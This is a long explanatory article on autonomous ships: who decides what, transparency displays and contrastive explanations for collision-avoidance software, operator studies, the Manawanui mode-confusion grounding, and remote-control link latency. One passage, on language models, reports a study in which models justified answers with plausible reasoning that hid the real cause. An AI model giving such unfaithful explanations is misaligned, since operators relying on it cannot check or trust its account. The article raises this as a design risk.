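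Stopping in a busy channel is therefore often unsafe and is better kept as a last resort. If enough of the ship's systems still work, it would usually be better to continue slowly, with a person in control, to a waiting area outside the channel. If they don't, the ship may need a tug already on hand or people on board who can take over. The right fallback changes along the route, and the record that accompanies a ship's certificate under the Code has space for different fallbacks in different phases of the voyage. A cautious owner could also keep the ship out of the channel unless it would still have a safe way out after any single failure.

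### The decisions left to people

Long before the voyage, people set the minimum CPA, when the software starts to act and how many ships it may handle. A wider CPA limit gives more room for error but leads to more manoeuvres, and in a narrow strait the software may find no course that satisfies it. Polaris Shipping, whose ore carrier is the subject of the unmanned-bridge study, told MarineLink that it wants to use operating data to "quantitatively define the boundary between human and automated operations". Such data can show how often conditions cross a proposed boundary, but people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable on either side.

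The master then approves the voyage plan, including how far the ship may stray from its track. In the worked encounter, the 40-degree turn takes own ship 1.3 miles off track by the closest approach. If the permitted deviation is half a mile, the ship exceeds it within four minutes. IMO wants the system to alert the master when circumstances require a deviation from the plan.

The Code doesn't specify whether a temporary avoiding turn counts as changing the plan, which would need the master's approval. If it always did, the software couldn't avoid a ship without waiting for a person. It seems more practical to approve a range of avoiding manoeuvres in advance and refer larger ones to the master. A wider range would let the software handle more encounters alone.

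The remaining cases are exceptions, in which two duties conflict, a ship ignores the rules, it is unclear in fog who should act, or a fallback would block a channel. The software may still propose a manoeuvre, but the master or operator has to decide whether to accept it. If they reject it, they need an override, which the Code requires to be simple to use, immediate in effect and independent of the system it overrides.

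## What operators need to see to judge the ship's decisions

An operator who has to accept or reject a manoeuvre can't judge it by its shape on the chart. In the crossing encounter, the system might propose turning 40 degrees to starboard, a textbook response that most officers would approve. But if the software has missed a fishing boat a mile off the starboard bow, the turn may take the ship straight towards it. A sound decision can also look wrong. If a ferry approaches from port and the ship holds its course, as rule 17 requires of a stand-on ship, the operator may think the software has frozen.

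Operators may have little time to judge the ship's decision. In one simulator experiment, officers had between one and two minutes from the first alert to the start of the manoeuvre. At 12 knots, a ship covers 370 metres in a minute, and an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read uses a third of that minute.

An operator who can't judge the manoeuvre in that time only appears to be in control, even with a final approval button, as researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) argue in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*.

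### Four things a display can show

Transparency is how far a system shows its operator what it perceives, what it intends and why. Designers can provide it in layers, which the operator can view separately or together. The layers proposed by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) in *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* cover the system's perceived information, internal reasoning, decisions and planned actions. For a supervisor, it helps to split the reasoning into how the system rates the risk and why it rejected other manoeuvres. In the crossing encounter, a display might show:

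| Layer | What the operator sees | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What the system perceives | A ship 4 miles away, 45 degrees to starboard, detected by radar and AIS | A missing boat or a wrong label |
| How it rates the risk | Collision in 14 minutes; crossing, own ship gives way | The wrong rule, or concern about the wrong ship |
| What it plans | Turn 40 degrees to starboard, pass 1.4 miles away, then return to the route | A path towards a shoal or a third ship |
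| Why it rejected alternatives | A 10-degree turn passes only 0.35 miles away; a port turn crosses the other ship's bow | A strange priority, or an option it never considered |

Each layer depends on the ones above it. If the software has missed the fishing boat, its risk rating, plan and reasons will be consistent with each other but wrong. The operator can find that mistake only by comparing the first layer with an unfiltered camera or radar image. If the software has detected every vessel but treated a head-on encounter as a crossing, the first layer will look correct and the mistake will appear in the second.

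In *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, Madsen and Kim (2024) want both transparency and alternative decisions that are easy to carry out.

### Supervising with only the planned route

The experiment with the one-to-two-minute window tested how well officers do when they see only the plan. Seven deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship through eight encounters in a full bridge simulator. The researchers took the encounters from real ferry crossings of Storfjorden, a fjord in western Norway, and wrote the system's proposals themselves, making some of them dangerous or poor. Experts had assessed beforehand whether each proposal called for intervention. The officers saw the original route and the proposed detour on a chart, with no reasons given for the detour.

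The officers did well in simple encounters and worse in complicated ones, and they differed greatly from one another. The published results imply that four of the eight encounters called for intervention. One officer intervened seven times, catching all four bad proposals but also overriding three of the four good ones. Another intervened twice, so must have let at least two bad proposals through.

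In one encounter, five of the seven officers took control although the experts considered the system's plan sound. Two of these officers then came dangerously close to another ship. When interviewed afterwards, they didn't know this had happened and thought they had handled the situation well.

The officers also rated how well they had understood the system's reasoning, and these ratings were not clearly related to how often they made the right decision. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason for caution about studies that ask participants whether a display helped them understand. Several officers who agreed with the manoeuvre took over unnecessarily because they wanted to start it sooner. A button for approving a plan early might have prevented these interventions.

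### Experiments with more transparent displays

Koen van de Merwe's group has done the most systematic work on adding the missing layers. For his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, he observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they use to avoid collisions, then developed display designs in workshops with five navigators. In a controlled experiment, 34 navigators supervised a collision-avoidance system at different levels of transparency and traffic complexity.

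Transparency affected situational awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Van de Merwe concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision. The workload result is encouraging because extra information could easily have overloaded people. But an operator may still spend longer reading a screen without finding the work harder.

*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter et al., 2025) reports more mixed results. The researchers built transparency layers from labels, diagrams and simulations of what would happen next, then tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured situational awareness with SAGAT, which freezes the simulation to ask participants questions. Participants preferred the layers that supported projection, the third level of situational awareness,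 but the layers didn't improve awareness at every level. The researchers also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

In slides for a 2024 talk, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Madsen gives a more favourable summary, listing better performance with the layers and improved projection. The two accounts are compatible if a good projection helps people see where the ships are heading but also makes them less inclined to intervene. Whether it is safe not to intervene depends on how often the system is wrong.

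Research outside shipping also generally favours transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 controlled experiments and found an overall trend in its favour, but the effects varied with the task, the kind of system and how well the main display integrated the information. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant operations, in which transparency helped operators when automation ran individual components but showed no such benefit when automation carried out whole procedures and had its own separate display. A system that plans and steers a ship through an encounter is closer to the second case.

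### Why navigators are sceptical

People's trust in a system is calibrated when they rely on it where it performs well and question it where it performs badly. More trust is therefore an improvement only if they trusted the system too little before.

In Sweden, 19 masters, officers, pilots, instructors and final-year students tried Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring, a decision-support system from the equipment maker Wärtsilä. They navigated three simulated encounters of about 25 minutes each, some with the system and some without. The system suggested changes of course or speed and could show on the chart how a manoeuvre would unfold, assuming that other ships held their course and speed. None of the participants viewed automated decision support negatively beforehand, so their later criticism is unlikely to reflect a general dislike of it.

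They found the system easy to use and valued the play-ahead function most. One called the system his "buddy". But they also called it a "black box" and wanted to know how it arrived at its suggestions. They all agreed it lacked seamanship, which they associated with seeing how one's own actions affect other vessels nearby. Several worried that navigators would stop thinking for themselves.

First impressions strongly affected how participants judged the advice. Participants tended to dismiss the system altogether if an early suggestion conflicted with their own plan, but were less concerned by later disagreements if the early suggestions had matched it. This is poor calibration, because the order in which suggestions arrive doesn't indicate whether the latest one is right. These findings come from group interviews, so they show what navigators thought of the system but not whether it improved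 their decisions.

A larger survey, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026), found similar caution. About half of its 66 complete responses came from captains or officers of the watch. Participants looked at pictures of a simple encounter and a crowded one and described what they would do. They then saw the pictures again with an assistant's recommendation and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

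Respondents mostly disagreed that the assistant was unreliable or deceptive, but were neutral on statements expressing trust in it. Their trust barely differed between the two encounters (p = 0.94). They generally said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. In their comments, they mentioned faulty sensors, GPS spoofing and junior officers who would never learn to judge traffic themselves.

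Respondents had little reason to change their decisions, because the assistant always recommended the correct action and most of them had already chosen it. Their trust in the assistant also stayed stable, but they never saw it make a mistake, so this is little evidence that their trust was well calibrated. The questions about the assistant's explanations seem to have measured three different things, which makes an overall score hard to interpret.

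### How a contrastive explanation works

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. A contrastive explanation answers that question by comparing the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built such explanations for the predictive controller that Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro published in 2016. The controller adds up the penalties for each possible manoeuvre and picks the one with the lowest total.

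The penalties below are invented to show the method in the crossing encounter:

| Objective | Proposed: 40 degrees to starboard | Original route | 40 degrees to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collision | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Follow COLREG | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Stay on the planned course | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 13 | 120 | 43 |

The software first compares the proposal with the original route and finds the objective with the largest reduction in points, which here is collision risk, down by 95. Points mean nothing to a navigator, so the software translates them into the passing distance, 1.4 miles compared with zero. It then compares the proposal with the port turn. Both turns avoid collision equally well, and the largest reduction is the 30 points for COLREG, so the screen shows the number of the rule that the port turn would break. A text template turns each result into a short sentence.

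This keeps explanations brief, and they reflect the actual calculation. But they cover only the objectives on which the proposal does better. In the example, the explanation would leave out that the original route is 8 points better on staying on course. Because the proposal always has the lowest total penalty, the software can find an objective on which it does better than any alternative with a higher total, even if the sensors missed a boat and the penalties leave it out.

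Jose and colleagues showed the explanations to four experienced officers, who watched videos of four encounters and accepted or declined each proposal. The officers found the explanations useful for understanding the system and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and their answers suggested a higher workload. One ignored the explanations in the first encounter because the plotted path was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The study couldn't test this because the officers could pause and rewind the videos.

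The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in the same encounter, with two ships approaching head-on. There, the officers wanted to call the other ships by radio and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from COLREG. Explaining the system's plan could not have given them that option. Three of the four officers also wanted to choose the alternative themselves, so they could ask about the manoeuvre they had in mind.

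### Rule references, adaptive displays and language models

If the display names the COLREG rule behind a manoeuvre, the operator can check whether that rule applies. For example, if the screen shows rule 15 and the ships are in thick fog, the operator can see that the software has applied a rule meant for vessels in sight of one another. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* recommends displays that trace decisions to COLREG. Navigators have tried the idea only on a small scale. Jose and colleagues tested explanations that could include a rule number, but they didn't measure whether this helped officers catch a misapplied rule.

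The same review proposes a display that adapts to the operator's workload and attention. Software would estimate both, possibly from brain activity measured through the scalp, and decide what to explain and when. An operator dealing with three alarms might get a single line of text, while one with time to spare might get the full comparison. The review presents this as a framework and doesn't test it on navigators.

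Software that decides when to show explanations may mistake an operator's confusion for calm and withhold an explanation when the operator needs it most. When the display changes, the operator also can't tell whether an empty space means there is nothing to report or the software has hidden something. Explanations on request avoid both problems, but the operator has to realise there is something to ask about. The officers in Jose and colleagues' study had mixed views on when explanations should appear.

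A language model could let the operator ask questions in ordinary words, such as "Why not slow down and pass behind the ferry?" Jose and colleagues list conversational AI as future work. Neither their study nor the survey and simulator experiments above tested explanations written by a language model.

The main risk is an answer that sounds right but doesn't give the real reason for the manoeuvre. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models often switched to A and justified the choice with plausible reasoning that never mentioned the pattern. A model that explains another program's decision has even less access to the real reason, unless it receives the planner's calculations. Similarly, some answers in the harbour tests of vision-language models gave sensible advice about a hazard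 the model had missed. A safer design would have the model retrieve the planner's figures and display them next to its answer, so that the operator can check the answer against them.

### Mode confusion and the loss of the *Manawanui*

All these displays depend on the operator knowing whether a person or the software is in control. Mode confusion occurs when someone believes a system is in one mode while it is in another, so their commands have an unexpected effect or none. HMNZS *Manawanui*, a crewed New Zealand naval ship, was lost off Samoa in October 2024 because of mode confusion.

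The New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) describes an incident on HMNZS Manawanui, which was surveying a reef with 75 people aboard. At about 18:15 on 5 October, the crew began a routine turn and came onto a heading of 340 degrees, towards land. When they tried to keep turning to the east, the ship did not respond. They concluded that the thruster controls had failed, but the autopilot was still engaged, so their commands to the thrusters had no effect.

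The crew then tried to stop the ship by putting the thrusters full astern, but it accelerated towards the reef. gCaptain's *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion* quotes the voyage recorder's transcript. The commanding officer reached the bridge 39 seconds before the grounding and asked whether the ship could still steer. Shortly afterwards, a member of the bridge team reported that the speed was 10 knots and rising, and that full astern was set but "nothing is happening". The ship struck the reef six seconds later. The crew did not disengage the autopilot until 18:27, about nine minutes after the grounding. Everyone survived, but the ship caught fire and sank the next morning.

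The procedure for a thruster failure should have prompted the crew to check that the ship was under manual control, but they didn't. According to ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship*, the head of the navy said a panel on the bridge would have shown that the autopilot was on. The inquiry attributed the grounding directly to human error. Its final report, summarised in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), added 12 contributing factors, including training, procedures, supervision and haste.

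A broken thruster control and an engaged autopilot look the same to someone moving a lever, because the ship doesn't respond in either case. Once the crew had decided the control had failed, each command that had no effect seemed to confirm it. Information that would have let them distinguish the two was available, but they had to think of looking for it.

A better design would put that information where the person is already looking. Moving a lever could trigger a message beside it that the autopilot is on and the lever is inactive. It could instead disengage the autopilot, but then someone might do so by accident by knocking the lever. Clear feedback is even more necessary on an autonomous ship, where different people or systems can control steering, speed and collision avoidance. An operator who takes over the steering might not realise that the software still controls the speed. The display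 therefore has to show who or what controls each function, and confirm when a command has changed that.

### Better judgement or readier acceptance

Supporters of explanations argue that operators who know why the ship made a decision can spot bad decisions. Critics argue that a fluent reason makes any decision more persuasive, including a bad one. Measuring trust, satisfaction or how often people agree with the system can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect those to rise. Counting correct decisions can't settle it either if the system is usually right.

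Suppose operators judge 100 proposals, of which 80 are sound and 20 faulty. These invented results compare two kinds of explanation:

| Display | Sound proposals accepted | Faulty proposals rejected | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 | 0.84 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Informative explanation | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 | 1.68 |

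Both explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 74 to 80. With the persuasive one, however, operators let 16 faulty manoeuvres through, up from 10. With the informative one they let through only 4. The last column measures how well people distinguish sound proposals from faulty ones, regardless of how readily they accept proposals in general:

d′ = z(share of sound proposals accepted) − z(share of faulty proposals accepted)

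The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The persuasive explanation barely changes d′, while the informative one doubles it.

A fair test therefore needs sound and faulty proposals, a group or session without explanations, and separate counts for the two kinds of mistake. It also needs a realistic time limit and some faults that the explanation can't reveal, such as a boat the system didn't detect. The Storfjorden experiment had faulty proposals and a time limit but only one display. The survey by Jirak and colleagues had no faulty proposals, and Jose and colleagues did not compare their explanations with a display that lacked them. The passive tendency that Madsen and colleagues observed could mean people were rightly leaving a good system alone, or that they had stopped checking it.

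Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, came closer to such a test. They gave participants a simple simulated collision-avoidance task and an aid that was highly reliable but sometimes wrong. They sometimes added a measure of confidence, based on how difficult the encounter was, to help participants judge when to follow the aid. Participants still sometimes followed it when they shouldn't have.

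Experiments outside shipping support both sides. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answers, right or wrong. But in 2016 Joseph Mercado and colleagues had volunteers plan missions for uncrewed vehicles with an assistant whose first recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants made better choices when they saw more of the assistant's reasoning and projections, without a higher workload or slower responses.

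The difference is probably due to how easily people can check the explanation. In a 2023 study using mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. On a ship, a sentence saying that a turn is safe gives the operator nothing to check. A more useful display would mark the vessels the software has taken into account next to a live radar picture. If the software has marked three vessels and the radar shows four, the operator can find the mistake in a few seconds.

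## How a ship is operated from shore

Equipment on the ship compresses the live radar picture and sends it to an operator ashore over a radio or satellite link. The operator's commands then travel back to the ship. Delays, limited data capacity and link failures restrict what the operator can safely do from land.

### From camera to rudder and back

Suppose a remote operator is bringing a small cargo ship alongside a quay. Each correction takes six steps:

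1. A camera takes a picture, and a computer on board compresses it.
2. A router sends it ashore by mobile network, direct radio or satellite.
3. The control station decodes it and displays it beside the radar, chart and engine readings.
4. The operator decides what to do and moves a lever.
5. The station sends the command to the ship, where a controller checks it and moves the rudder or thruster.
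6. A sensor measures the rudder's actual position, and the ship sends this back as confirmation.

An ordinary high-definition camera produces about 1.2 gigabits of data per second (1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 24 bits × 25 pictures). Compression typically cuts this to around 5 megabits per second (Mbps), mainly by sending a complete picture now and then and only the changes in between. Compression loses some fine detail, so a boat four pixels wide may blur into the waves. If some data is lost in transmission, the picture can stay damaged until the next complete one arrives.

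The network may account for only a small part of the delay. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports tests of a remotely driven car on commercial mobile networks. On 5G, a picture typically took 190 milliseconds to travel from the camera to the driver's screen, and a turn of the remote steering wheel took 311 milliseconds to reach the car's steering. The whole loop took about half a second, not counting the driver's reaction time. A message can cross a good 5G network and return in about 40 milliseconds, so most of the half-second probably came from the cameras, computers, screens and motors. An earlier test on 4G and 5G measured nearly 800 milliseconds for the steering alone.

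The confirmation in step 6 matters because a lever ashore shows only what the operator ordered. If the order was 20 degrees of rudder and the display shows 5, the rudder may still be moving, the reading may be old or the steering gear may have failed. The operator needs to see both values and the age of the reading to tell these cases apart.

### Steering, setting waypoints and supervising

An operator ashore can steer the ship directly, give it waypoints or headings to follow, or supervise it while it navigates by itself. The figures below are rough working values.

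| Way of operating | What the operator sends | Data from the ship | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct steering | Continuous rudder and engine orders | Live video from several cameras, often 20 Mbps or more | Under about a second, and less beside a quay |
| Waypoints or headings | A new position, heading or speed from time to time | Position, radar tracks and status, 0.1 to 1 Mbps, plus pictures for checking | A few seconds in open water |
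| Supervision | Approvals, limits and overrides | Similar while all is well, live video when something goes wrong | A few seconds, until the operator has to steer |

Setting a ship's heading from shore needs little data because a controller on board makes the small corrections. Hegarty, Omerdic and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Comparison of GEO and LEO Satellite Communication Systems*, tested this with an underwater robot off southern Ireland. An operator on land changed the robot's heading one degree at a time and its depth in steps of 10 centimetres, while the robot held its position automatically. This took about 0.12 Mbps from the ship and 0.03 Mbps towards it, and it worked even with a satellite delay of 0.6 seconds. A robot hovering under water is an easier case than a ship in traffic, but in both cases the operator chooses the heading and the controller on board holds it.

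*Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, by Lynch, Banks and colleagues, describes a finer scale from the industry body Maritime UK. At its "delegated" level, the ship announces its planned action and carries it out unless the operator objects within a set time. If the link fails during that time, the ship receives no objection, just as if the operator had agreed. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether the ship should go ahead without an answer, which may be right for avoiding a collision but is harder to justify for entering a port.

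Supervising a ship on a quiet watch takes little bandwidth, but an operator who suddenly has to take over the steering needs live video from several cameras. The owner therefore has to provide a link with enough bandwidth for a takeover, even where coverage is poor.

### How far a ship travels during a delay

At 12 knots a ship moves about 6 metres per second. With the nearest traffic a mile away, a one-second delay makes no practical difference. Near a quay the ship is slower, but at 2 knots it still covers a metre per second and the remaining gap may be only a few metres. Delay also makes overcorrection more likely. The operator moves a lever, sees no change and moves it further, and then both orders take effect. Ships respond slowly anyway, so it can be hard to tell whether the picture is delayed or the ship has not yet responded.

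Specialists in remote pilotage interviewed for *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) said that delays above about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres. The classification society Bureau Veritas appears to allow longer delays. *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel, 2025) gives the society's limits as 2.5 seconds for video and one second for remote control. A system at both limits would have a total delay of 3.5 seconds, during which a ship at 2 knots moves 3.6 metres, a large distance beside a quay.

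A ship at 12 knots covers one nautical mile during a five-minute outage. In the earlier crossing encounter, the ships were 14 minutes from collision, so such an outage would use up more than a third of the time left.

An operator can make up for a slow link by slowing the ship, so that it travels less far during the delay. Gomes and Wang (2026) refined this idea in *HRRC on the Farm* for farm vehicles using OneWeb, a low-orbit satellite network whose delays vary widely. A fixed speed limit has to allow for the worst delay. Their software instead predicts a delay that the link will stay below with a chosen reliability, so the vehicle can go faster when the predicted delay is short. On delays recorded in an American farming region, this allowed speeds up to 139 per cent higher. A ship can't change speed as quickly as a tractor, but an operator could use a similar forecast to choose when to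 begin the final approach.

### Delays and outages in trials

A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 kilometres up. A signal needs at least 0.24 seconds to travel from ship to shore through it, so a round trip takes at least 0.48 seconds however good the equipment is. Satellites in low orbit, such as Starlink's at about 550 kilometres, reduce the round-trip travel time to under a hundredth of a second.

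*FjordLink* (Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel, 2025) provides the table's largest set of measurements at sea. It compares Starlink with two German 5G networks over four months aboard a research vessel in the Kiel Fjord. The figures are for the vessel under way.

| Link | Trial | Typical round trip | Slowest 1% take longer than | Upload from the ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geostationary satellite | Hegarty and colleagues | 627 ms | Not given | 1.7 Mbps |
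| Starlink | Hegarty and colleagues | 91 ms | Not given | 13 Mbps |
| Starlink | Denizer and colleagues | 46 ms | 82 ms | 36 Mbps |
| 5G, Deutsche Telekom | Denizer and colleagues | 38 ms | 450 ms | 49 Mbps |
| 5G, Vodafone | Denizer and colleagues | 41 ms | 1,376 ms | 41 Mbps |

The three links in the Kiel Fjord had similar typical delays, but they differed much more in the longest 1 per cent of delays, which matter more to someone steering. The 5G networks got worse towards the edge of their coverage, while Starlink's delay rose only briefly when the dish switched satellites. In port, the longest 1 per cent of delays started at 107 to 185 milliseconds, depending on the link. Starlink's weaker point was upload capacity, which varied so much that Denizer and colleagues recommend adjusting the video quality to match it.

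Bokern and colleagues remotely controlled a test vessel fitted with four cameras in a harbour and found that the signal weakened near cranes and dry docks. On Deutsche Telekom's 5G network, commands took an average of 283 milliseconds and the cameras lost 3 to 5 per cent of their data. On Vodafone's older 4G network, commands took 625 milliseconds and the cameras lost 15 to 24 per cent. Both networks were generally within the delay limits, but the heavy losses on 4G disrupted the video, so a system that meets its delay limits can still be unfit for steering. When a second control station connected over 4G, the vessel lost its connection.

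There is less evidence on outages. Hegarty and colleagues recorded one geostationary outage in a day, lasting about 52 seconds, or 0.06 per cent of the time. A low-orbit terminal on Australian coastal waters worked for 99.60 per cent of eight days, according to the NSW Government's *LEO satellite technology solves connectivity black spots along NSW waterways*. That leaves about 46 minutes without service. If those minutes came all at once, a ship at 12 knots would travel about 9 nautical miles without a connection. Neither trial lasted long enough to give a reliable yearly rate.

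Combining links helps if they fail independently. Two such links, each down 0.4 per cent of the time, or about 35 hours a year, would both be down at once for only about 8 minutes a year. But if they share a router, a power supply or a mast, one fault can disable both. SatNews' *Satellite breakthrough for autonomous shipping* (2023) describes how Seafar, a company that operates ships remotely, set out to combine 4G and 5G with satellite for coastal cargo ships. Mobile coverage normally fades offshore, but *Digital transformation*, from the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), mentions an experimental maritime version of 4G that reaches up to 100 kilometres from the coast.

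### When capacity falls or the link fails

Under the MASS Code, IMO wants designers to rank the ship's data in advance so that the most important data still gets through when capacity falls. The ranking belongs in the document that describes how the ship will operate. IMO leaves the order to the designer, but a sensible one might be:

1. Stop and override commands, and messages showing which station has control
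2. Position, heading, speed and critical alarms
3. Radar tracks and AIS reports
4. One forward camera at reduced quality
5. The other cameras and sound
6. Maintenance data and recordings

The ship drops the lowest-priority data first. Suppose it loses its low-orbit link and switches to a geostationary one with 1.7 Mbps. The link can no longer carry four camera feeds at 5 Mbps each, so the operator might keep one feed at 1 Mbps and use the remaining capacity for other data. They can still command the ship but have lost most of the view, so they should stop steering directly and let the ship hold its heading.

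A German project on remote-controlled tugs made a similar choice. In *Remote-Controlled Tug Operation via VR/AR*, Byeon, Grundmann and Burmeister tested a scale model with two radio links and a satellite link. The system turned off the 360-degree video whenever it used the satellite link, and it showed the operator a quality rating for each link. The project left open what to show the operator in place of the video.

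To detect a complete loss of connection, a controller on the ship can exchange short messages with the shore station, for example once a second, and treat the link as lost after several failures in a row. If the controller allowed only one second for each reply, at least 1 per cent of the checks on the slower 5G network in Kiel would have failed. But a longer wait keeps the last steering order in force for longer, and a ship turning at half a degree per second swings 5 degrees in ten seconds and 30 degrees in a minute.

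If the link to shore is lost, a ship that depends entirely on remote steering has nobody to steer it, while an autonomous ship that was only being supervised may be able to continue for a while. The onboard controller should steady the ship first. If the link doesn't return, it should then start the response planned for that part of the route, which may be a fallback state.

The operator also needs information during the outage, and Hansa (2021) describes a plan to provide it with a digital twin, a computer model of the ship. Such a model can estimate where the ship has gone, but this is a form of dead reckoning, the method that misled the crew of the *Marco Polo*. The display has to show that the position is a prediction and how uncertain it has become.

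### What the operator loses ashore

Seafarers judge how a ship will behave from what they see, hear and feel, a skill they call ship sense. An officer may notice from the motion that the waves are getting steeper, or from the vibration that the engine is straining. Engineers told Man and Persson that an unusual sound or smell had alerted them to developing faults before any alarm went off. Operators ashore depend on sensors for such clues.

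A remote operator also sees less than an officer on board. On a conventional bridge, SOLAS requires a horizontal view of at least 225 degrees from the conning position, where an officer directs the ship, and the officer can see more by walking to the window. A remote operator has to choose a camera or divide their attention between several screens. They may miss brief exchanges with the crew of a nearby boat, and they lose the gestures that people on the same bridge use with each other.

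The operator is also in no danger if the ship sinks. This might make them less alert to a developing emergency, or calmer and better able to think. Researchers can't easily use simulators to test which effect is stronger, because participants are safe whether they play a bridge officer or a remote operator.

In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe expects operators of mature automated ships to intervene so rarely that they lose both skills and ship sense. Experienced officers will bring some ship sense ashore, but operators who have never served at sea will have to acquire it another way.

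### The MUNIN trials

MUNIN, a European Union project on uncrewed bulk carriers for ocean voyages, built a prototype control centre. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-day test of the centre with four master mariners and a ship's engineer.

The operator's workstation had a dashboard for each of six simulated ships, plus a chart, a weather map and a display for speed and steering. Each dashboard had nine panels, each with a green, yellow or red flag. Yellow called for attention and red for immediate action. An operator who needed help asked a supervisor, who could call in a captain or an engineer. The captain could also steer a ship by joystick from a separate room.

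The mariners had about two hours of preparation and then went through five scenarios. Two involved engine faults, and one involved heavy weather. In another, a ship failed to give way as COLREG required. In the last, they had to steer through a channel to an anchorage and hand the ship to a boarding crew. They took turns as operator and captain, and the researchers observed and interviewed them.

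Alarms caused much of the trouble. Some sounded too late or not at all, and one operator missed an alarm while busy with other tasks. A participant said they would probably miss alarms that had no sound. Another complained, "I didn't have the sense of the urgency." They lacked the onboard cameras and sound they wanted for checking the alarms.

The organisation of the centre added to the delay. In the engine scenarios, the operator soon asked for help because the problem was outside his expertise. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could handle the situation and later admitted to calling the captain late. The captain had to make the final decision after hearing about it second-hand. Man and colleagues recommend alarms that come earlier than on a bridge and show how a problem is developing. They also warn against simply copying the bridge ashore.

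The trials involved five people using unfinished software with technical faults, and no comparison group did the same tasks on a bridge, so the results don't measure how much worse people perform ashore. They do show how the effects of a late alarm, a hesitant operator and an uninformed captain can accumulate. Better software could fix the late alarm, but the other two problems depend more on procedures and training.

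Adnan, Wang and Perera (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a later simulation study from SINTEF and UiT The Arctic University of Norway, *Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels*. They found that operators may make poorer decisions in complex traffic because they have limited awareness of the situation, and concluded that the centre should provide tools that support awareness. Because this is a single case study, it can show how the problem arises but cannot establish how common it is.

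### Video, sound and touch as substitutes

In the German tug project, Byeon and colleagues used a virtual-reality headset to place the operator on an artificial bridge. They first compared hand-held controllers with the physical levers that tug captains normally use, and the operator preferred the levers because he could feel their position. In the tests with the scale model, he felt he was missing less information with live 360-degree video than in the simulator, and he noticed no significant delay. The researchers say that only a test on a real tug can show whether the idea works.

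*Enhancing Maritime Navigation with Mixed Reality* (Ujkani, Hohnrath and colleagues, 2024) compared a headset with a touch screen for remote pilotage. Three experienced mariners tried both on a Baltic ferry and found them about equally usable. Some had eye strain after 10 to 15 minutes in the headset. They also considered the video too poor for real work, especially at night.

The camera's resolution helps to explain this complaint. It spread 3,840 pixels over 360 degrees, or about 11 per degree. At 2 nautical miles, each pixel covers 6 metres, so a 10-metre boat is less than two pixels wide and the operator can miss it despite the wide view. A person with normal eyesight can distinguish details about six times finer.

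The trial also left out much of what makes remote work difficult. For practical reasons, the "shore" equipment was on the ferry and used its Wi-Fi network, so the participants could still feel the ship moving and the pictures didn't have to cross a mobile or satellite link.

Researchers at NTNU developed a workstation called Prometheus, which combines a 225-degree display, sound that seems to come from the right direction and controls that give feedback through touch. They refined it over seven rounds of design and tested it with the small ferry *milliAmpere1*. The Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports substantially better situation awareness and a lower mental load, but gives no figures. The features were also tested together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

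Sound and motion take less bandwidth to transmit than video. A microphone needs perhaps 0.1 Mbps, and a few numbers per second are enough to describe how the ship rolls and pitches. There is little evidence yet on whether reproducing that motion ashore would improve operators' decisions, and it might make them seasick.

### From demonstrations to working centres

Companies showed in 2017 that a person can steer a vessel from far away. Riviera's *Svitzer and Rolls-Royce demonstrate remote control tug operations* describes how, in June, a captain in a Copenhagen office berthed the 28-metre tug *Svitzer Hermod*, took it out again and turned it through a full circle. Two months later, an operator in San Diego manoeuvred a supply vessel in the North Sea by satellite for four hours. Riviera's *Svitzer tackles tug remote control challenges* reports that the operator combined manual control with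 dynamic positioning, a system that holds a vessel in place with its thrusters.

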